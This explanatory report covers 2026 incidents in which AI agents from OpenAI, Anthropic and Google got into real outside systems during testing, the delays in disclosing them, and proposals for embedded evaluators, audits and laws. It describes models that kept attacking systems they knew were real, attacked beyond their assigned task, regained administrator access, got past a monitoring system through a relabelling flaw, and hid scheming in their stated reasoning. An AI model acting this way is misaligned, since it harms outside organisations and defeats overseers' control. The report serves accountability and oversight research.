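At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had used, said there was no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and offered a briefing. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until a routine check almost 36 hours later.

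The agency's security staff began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. They reported it to the national cyber security centre. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, heard about it at the end of that week. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email. The email had arrived as an ordinary report of a software flaw, and the agency handled it as one for several days.

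Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and the use of a public mailbox, and said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accepted the criticism. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). His remark suggests that OpenAI had been waiting for more complete information.

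That is a poor reason for the 29 days. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw in its server on 15 September, so OpenAI had known about it for at least a month while the agency did not. A private warning would not have helped attackers, and it would have let the agency start repairs in August. OpenAI had shown in July that it could move faster, when it told the maker of its own server software about a flaw within a day or so.

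The government's 14-day delay is easier to defend, because an announcement before the repair could have drawn attackers to the portal. But the documents show that officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, so the timing was partly about public relations.

Accounts of the agent's other activity in Australia differ. It approached three more government websites, those of the national health statistics institute, the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it had behaved there as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). The premiers of Victoria and New South Wales said the breach had affected their agencies. According to Information Age's timeline, the agent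 tried and failed to get non-public data from the health statistics institute, which is hard to reconcile with Marles's description.

Even after OpenAI's notice, the Australian government knew only about its own case. According to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026), Albanese had not heard of the dozens of other incidents, some involving US government websites, when he made his announcement. He therefore could not have told Australians whether theirs was an isolated accident or one of many.

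### Anthropic's search of its old test records

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it stopped all hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes.

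The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, so a test that was supposed to be harmless gave the models real targets.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real but carried on. In another case, harmful software published by Claude Mythos 5 was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the models' different behaviour because these were separate accidents, not a controlled comparison.

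Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, except for one that it could not reach. The other two had not noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face had found its attacker's traces by itself, but these two might never have known if Anthropic had not told them.

Almost all of the delay came before 23 July. Anthropic had had the evidence since April, in test records that nobody had examined closely enough. It acknowledged that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Once it looked, it found the incidents within a day, notified the organisations three days later and told the public three days after that. Mythos 5 reached customers on 9 June, but Anthropic did not date the incidents individually, so outsiders cannot tell whether that model's intrusion came before its release.

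Google's Gemini models also got into outside systems in May, which was confirmed around 19 September. It is unclear how much of the roughly four-month gap came from slow detection and how much from slow disclosure without knowing when Google discovered the intrusions and when it notified the people affected.

Government testers also had an accident. In runs from 25 to 28 July, UK AISI's agents acted against real people, and the incident became public within about ten days. That was the shortest delay of any case here that someone other than the victim announced first. The incident also shows that giving a model to an independent tester can create some of the danger the test is meant to measure.

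### UK AISI's result on GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's other late disclosure was a test result, which it published on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. The institute had tested whether a pre-release version of the model would attack systems outside its assigned task. The model attacked such systems without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test took place in a simulation, which the model may have recognised, and OpenAI's filters for hacking requests were off, so the percentages don't describe the public product. But OpenAI's agents had also been running without the public filters when they attacked Hugging Face, so the result was relevant to anyone judging how safely a developer could use such a model internally.

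Two days before the rollout, OpenAI had said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, so customers knew it was exceptionally good at hacking. But OpenAI had also reported reassuring results from its own test of overreach, in which Astra never went beyond the authorised target, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. Both results could be correct, because the tests used different tasks and Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of overreach that OpenAI tested. The British figure, which came out after customers had started using the model, shows that the apparent improvement depended on the test. A reader who had only OpenAI's figure would have concluded that the problem was largely solved.

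OpenAI also said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. According to the company's technical report, agents running on another model in Astra's family regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network on 19 July. That model had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour, so the event is weak evidence about Astra itself. An outside evaluator of Astra would still have wanted to know about it.

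UK AISI was testing a pre-release version, so it had probably made the measurements before the rollout. If so, the delay came from analysis, review and publication. It was about as long as the wait for the joint British and American reports of 2024. But GPT-6 Astra was far more capable than the models in those reports, so a delay of the same length carried more risk.

### Harm without a release date

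METR had argued that a model can be dangerous before its release, and the incidents of 2026 provided real examples. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used. The agent that entered the Medicare portal also ran on an internal model, and one of Anthropic's three intrusions involved an internal model too.

A review in the weeks before release would not have covered this prototype, which was never going to be released. The US framework's 30-day review would not have helped either, because the prototype had no partners or launch date to count back from. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the harm arose during tests of hacking ability. More testing by the same methods would have created more opportunities for such accidents, unless the developers had also improved containment and monitoring.

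The intrusions are evidence of how models behave with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI and Anthropic both said the protections on their public products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. If so, the immediate danger to the public came from the developers' own use of the models, which outsiders knew the least about.

### Why disclosure took so long

Companies and governments have good reasons to wait before making an incident public. They may need to find out what happened, fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, or protect the victims.

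Part of the delay in the Hugging Face case was time spent investigating. OpenAI needed a day to connect the alert of 19 July with the attack, and five more weeks to produce a detailed report. Early accounts contained mistakes and gaps. Dubach notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that other published claims about the attack were softened. He argues that dated corrections are a normal part of reporting and not a sign that it has failed. This favours announcing early and correcting later, which is roughly what OpenAI did in July and what Kwon said it should have done for Medicare.

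The need for repairs could explain the last days of delay in the Medicare case, when Services Australia was still securing its portal. It could also explain the delay in disclosing the flaw in OpenAI's server software, which other organisations might have been using. Protecting victims explains why Anthropic did not name the three organisations and held back most of the transcripts. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week, and was discussing a review in which METR would see all of the transcripts.

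The need to make repairs and protect victims is a reason to delay a public announcement, but it is also a reason to tell the affected organisation immediately. Only the need to investigate can justify a delay in telling the organisation, and only until the developer has good evidence that an intrusion took place. By that standard, Anthropic's three-day delay is defensible, but OpenAI's 29-day delay in the Medicare case is not.

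The longest delays occurred because nobody had looked, not for any of these reasons. Nobody examined Anthropic's records for about three months, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion. Both cases came to light because the Hugging Face attack led the two companies to search their records. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, or if its credentials had not matched those in OpenAI's files, the other cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

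The reasons also fit the Astra result poorly. The attack was simulated, so there was no victim to protect or outside system to repair. UK AISI may have needed time to check its analysis, or OpenAI may have needed time to strengthen its safeguards. But a short summary on release day could have warned customers without describing how the model carried out the attack.

### The cases that remain undisclosed

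The six cases became public because a victim noticed an attack, or because a company or government found something and decided to announce it. They are therefore not a random sample, and their average lag is a poor guide to the lag of a typical incident. The table also leaves out incidents that are still secret, whose lags are growing. An intrusion from May that was still secret in December had a lag of at least six months, longer than any in the table.

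On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had told it about more than 80 times the company lost control of its agents during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to an NBC News report on the complaint, relayed by SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). If both figures are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of them.

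Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody outside the company. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set and answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

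OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over something every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The second point is a good reason not to rank companies by their known incidents, because a developer that searches billions of runs and publishes some of what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025, so its number of known incidents may rise even if its current models are behaving better.

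After the Australian case, companies could at first still choose whether to make such intrusions public, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* noted in November.

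## Rules and proposals for wider access (August to December 2026)

By December 2026, developers, researchers and governments had adopted or proposed measures to give outside evaluators more time and access, share their findings with more parties, and limit companies' control over what evaluators publish. Most of these measures still depend on the developer's consent.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

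An embedded evaluator works for an independent organisation but has much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. The evaluator can follow a model from training onwards, so the work doesn't have to fit into the last days before a release. The evaluator can also test models that the company never plans to release, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

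In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such a team with "ongoing access". He promised desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged employee-like access at his company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both commitments and proposes how companies should carry them out. The paper's lead author had earlier helped devise the three levels of evaluator access.

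METR had already tried the idea in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one setting on the computer gave an agent's activity a different label, so the system missed it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester sending requests to the model from outside could not have found the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

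Evaluators also have reasons to watch a model during training. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which it wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model can also learn to scheme during training and then learn to describe its reasoning innocuously, so the finished version may show no trace of behaviour that was visible earlier. A developer's own tests can miss such problems. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model called "Hacker-Opus", although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

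#### The proposed design

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to begin with three aspects of a developer's internal use of AI: how it monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they behave as the developer intends. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work. If they asked for more, the developer would have to agree or give a specific reason for refusing.

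They would test systems directly, interview staff and read internal records, then check each kind of evidence against the others. For example, a written policy might require staff to review every alarm within a day, while the logs show that alarms go unreviewed for a week.

The paper recommends keeping evaluators at AI companies continuously, just as each US nuclear plant has at least two resident government inspectors. Scheduled visits leave gaps and give a company time to prepare. A company that decides when to invite evaluators may choose a time when it expects a good result.

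The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, covering their findings, evidence, doubts and any recommendations the company had not yet acted on. The company could remove sensitive information under narrow rules, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any removal affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body. Once the practice is more mature, they would also take them to a government agency if the board failed to act.

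Quarterly reports are slow for this industry. A new model could take the lead on Epoch AI's capability index and lose it between two reports. The paper also calls for targeted investigations after serious incidents. These could inform the public sooner, but only if the contract allowed the evaluators to publish before the next quarterly report.

#### What companies had put in place by December

Anthropic gave six METR employees access in October. They have company hardware and office space, and can see roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers or competitors if the company published it. Evaluators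 can examine this information privately and publish their evidence and conclusions.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.

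OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has the longest announced assignment, with six people working at the company for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for attempts by models to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can bring them out, whether they happen during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice them.

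The evaluation non-profit Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the other two assignments. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The research company Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

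| Evaluators and developer | People and time | Access | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | A report with redactions |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | Transcripts, but no way to query the model or reach infrastructure data directly | A detailed report |
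| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on monitoring, July and August | One person from each, three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, with no announced end | Similar to internal risk staff, with exceptions | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people, four months | Limited to the agreed project | Public reports, including on the limits of its work |
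| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its assessment of those tests |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the November agreements and considers the evaluators credible, but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge. OpenAI gives evaluators access "based on what each evaluation needs", which is narrower than employee-level access. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

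His criticism is persuasive. An evaluator who sees only what a defined project requires is less likely to find problems that nobody was looking for, and finding them is one of the main reasons to work inside a company. But narrow projects are easier to staff and secure, which is an advantage for a first attempt, and OpenAI has said that further embedded work will follow.

#### Who controls the report

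Evaluators can learn much more inside a company than they are able to tell the public. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research reviewed how OpenAI monitored its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted. The summary came out on 22 October, 72 days after the review ended.

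Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, according to one of Reuters' sources. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. METR can also publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

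These rights matter because readers need to know that a report is incomplete in order to judge it. But the rights don't give readers the missing information, and a developer and an evaluator may honestly disagree about whether a detail is a trade secret or evidence of danger.

#### Costs and objections

Companies mainly object that evaluators working in their offices will see and overhear valuable secrets, then perhaps join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk. Developers can give evaluators company laptops, log what they do, keep them away from unrelated projects and require a waiting period before they join a rival. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to join a competitor without waiting.

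A harder objection to answer is that a voluntary evaluation can embarrass the company that agrees to it, or produce documents that a court later orders the company to hand over, while a company that refuses avoids both risks. The paper gives the example of Capital One, an American bank that was ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. It suggests contracts that govern how evaluators handle such orders, but says developers will still have to bear much of the risk, since evaluators are there to find problems. A law that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of refusing.

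Independence is also a problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its outlook. The paper suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the evaluators' findings.

Money can create a similar dependence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has more commercial reason than a non-profit to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

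The direct costs of wider access include staff time, security checks and supervision. An undetected fault can cost far more. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The shortage of qualified evaluators may be a more serious problem than the expense, because METR and a few similar organisations would have to move staff from pre-release tests and research.

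### Audits of the whole company

An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues proposed in January that auditors examine four groups of risks at frontier companies: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. These audits would address the lack of access and give outsiders a way to compare companies.

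The proposal uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. These are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3.

| Level | What it means | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
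| AAL-3 | Still deeper checks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically if any of them changed. If an auditor approved a filter and the developer then replaced it, customers could no longer rely on the approval. This handles rapid change better than an annual certificate, but it works only if someone outside the company learns of the change. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

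The public might see only a summary or a redacted version. The company's board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Readers would have to trust the auditor, so the proposal tries to stop auditors from favouring the company that pays them. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable opinion. A non-profit body modelled on the US regulator of accounting firms could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

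The most obvious objection is that audits may turn into form-filling that lags behind the technology. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when new problems appear. This flexibility makes superficial audits less likely, but it makes companies harder to compare. Strict accreditation could also slow growth in the number of auditors, who are already too few. Few companies have a strong reason to pay for an audit that might embarrass them, so Brundage and colleagues propose using insurance and government purchasing to encourage demand.

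### Telling governments before training begins

In 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their models before and during training, where appropriate. They also promised to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, turned this general promise into a list. Before a large training run, a company would report:

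- when it expects training to start and finish
- how much computing it expects to use, and where
- what kinds of data the model will learn from
- how capable and how dangerous it expects the model to be
- how it will watch for surprises during training
- how it protects the project from theft and sabotage
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Governments would learn of a powerful model before the company announced it, and evaluators could prepare their tests months ahead. After release, anyone with the original report could check whether the testers got as many weeks as the company had planned.

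Governments could also check some of the figures against one another. Suppose a company reports that it will train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time, the run will use

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

If the company had reported a total of 5 × 10^25, officials could ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. They could also question a forecast of the model's ability that looked low for a run of that size. More computing and data generally produce a more capable model, but the relationship is too loose to predict specific dangerous abilities.

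Companies could prepare the list with little extra work, because they need nearly all of this information to plan the run. The more serious objection is that competitors could use the dates and computing figures to guess when a model will come out, how good it will be and what it cost. Belfield suggests dividing the information between the public and the government. For example, a company might state publicly that its security meets its own commitments, and tell the government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached.

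This answer protects secrets reasonably well, but it gives the public only the vaguer information and depends on governments being able to protect the rest. When Belfield wrote, a US executive order required some reports of this kind, but the government has since rescinded it. Advance notice also informs more people earlier without giving anyone outside the company access to test the model.

### Outside assessors for the US framework

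The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, criticises how Executive Order 14409 assigns decisions about covered frontier models. On the federation's reading, the NSA director sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a technical mistake. The federation also objects to the lack of criteria for trusted partners.

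The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings, cybersecurity experience and contracts with the department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use.

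Under a separate proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital network or a water company could then see whether it might qualify for early access.

An extra assessor would need money and would use some of the government's 30 days with a model. The federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already have the staff and facilities. This is a good argument about money, but the federation's case is weaker on time unless the centres prepare their tests before a model arrives.

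The assessors would also be paid by the government, so they would be independent only of developers. They could catch an error in a benchmark but would find it harder to resist an agency that wanted a particular answer. The test results would still be classified. The government could publish the partner criteria first, since that would cost less and reveal little that an attacker could use.

### The White House Accord

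On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, maintain an internal team to check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord says turning the promises into law may make sense "over time", but does not ask for immediate legislation.

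Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to CNA (2026). Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, was not among them.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controlling how models behave |
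| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim for a first board committee meeting on compliance |

A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards exist. Until then, the auditor can learn the company's systems but can't judge them against the standards.

The public should see an announcement of each company's process by the end of December. None of the milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, give the auditor a minimum period with a model, or delay a release because of what the auditor finds. The board committee will receive reports, but possibly no one else outside management will.

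Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump himself described as self-policing. But it gave six competitors the same deadlines within about two months, and OpenAI cited it when announcing its embedded evaluators, so the accord may have made it harder for a company to do nothing. The signatories' plan to meet regularly to set standards could also create a legal problem. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI developers of coordinating to slow development.

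### What the law requires

Binding rules mostly require developers to report what they have done. They give outsiders much less access to unreleased models.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

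These powers would have helped the Commission in the spring, when it spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has no general right to examine every model before release.

The EU's code of practice gives outside evaluators an earlier opportunity to test models. As Charnock and colleagues note, companies that sign it must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. Around the time of a model's release, the companies must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on its risks. Signing is voluntary, the code allows exceptions, and the public may receive only a summary of the report.

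California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report covering their risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

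The law is unusual because it covers models that the public can't yet use. However, it gives the state summaries rather than the models themselves. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the law doesn't require developers to warn an organisation whose systems a model has entered. In October 2026, California also passed laws that create a way to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

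New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The short deadline should help officials respond, but the Act doesn't give them or outside testers access to a model before release.

A 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with the law. They must also publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor will need access to company records, but the annual compliance audit does not test each new model, and a company could release several models between audits.

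Developers may object that different state rules add to their paperwork, and that incident reports could reveal weaknesses before anyone has fixed them. Regulators can keep the most sensitive details confidential, as California does. That protects companies and their users, but the public then learns only what officials choose to publish, which may be little. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover internal risk management, company governance and independent evaluation nationwide, but lawmakers were still considering it in October.

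### The measures compared

| Measure | Main gap it addresses | Outside access before release? | What the public gets | Position in early December 2026 | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Time and access | Yes, from training onwards | Evaluators' reports, with redactions | Under way at Anthropic; first phase agreed at OpenAI | Risk to trade secrets; companies choose the evaluators |
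| Third-party audits | Access, and unverified company claims | Yes, if the audit covers unreleased models | Summaries or redacted reports | Proposal, with partial versions in the accord and Illinois law | Few auditors, usually paid by the company |
| Reports before training | Too few parties informed | No, only information about the model | The less sensitive details | Proposal based on a general promise from 2024 | Competitors could learn a company's plans |
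| Research centres as assessors | No outside check on the NSA's decisions | Yes, for the centres | No test results | Proposal | More time; assessors depend on government money |
| Published partner criteria | Unclear rules on who gets early access | Only for partners that qualify | The criteria | Proposal | Officials lose some freedom of choice |
| White House Accord | Access, through an external auditor | Possible, but no minimum | An announcement of each company's process | Voluntary; first deadline on 31 December | No enforcement and no duty to publish findings |
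| EU rules | Access, and too few parties informed | For evaluators under the voluntary code; no general right for the Commission | At most a summary of the risk report | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Strongest powers apply once a model is on the market |
| California's SB 53 | No duty to publish or report | No | A safety framework and a report on each new model | In force since 1 January 2026 | Relies on the company's own account |
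| New York's RAISE Act | No duty to publish or report | No | A safety plan | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Relies on the company's own account |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Unverified company claims | Not tied to a release | A safety framework | Passed in 2026 | The annual audit checks compliance, not each model |
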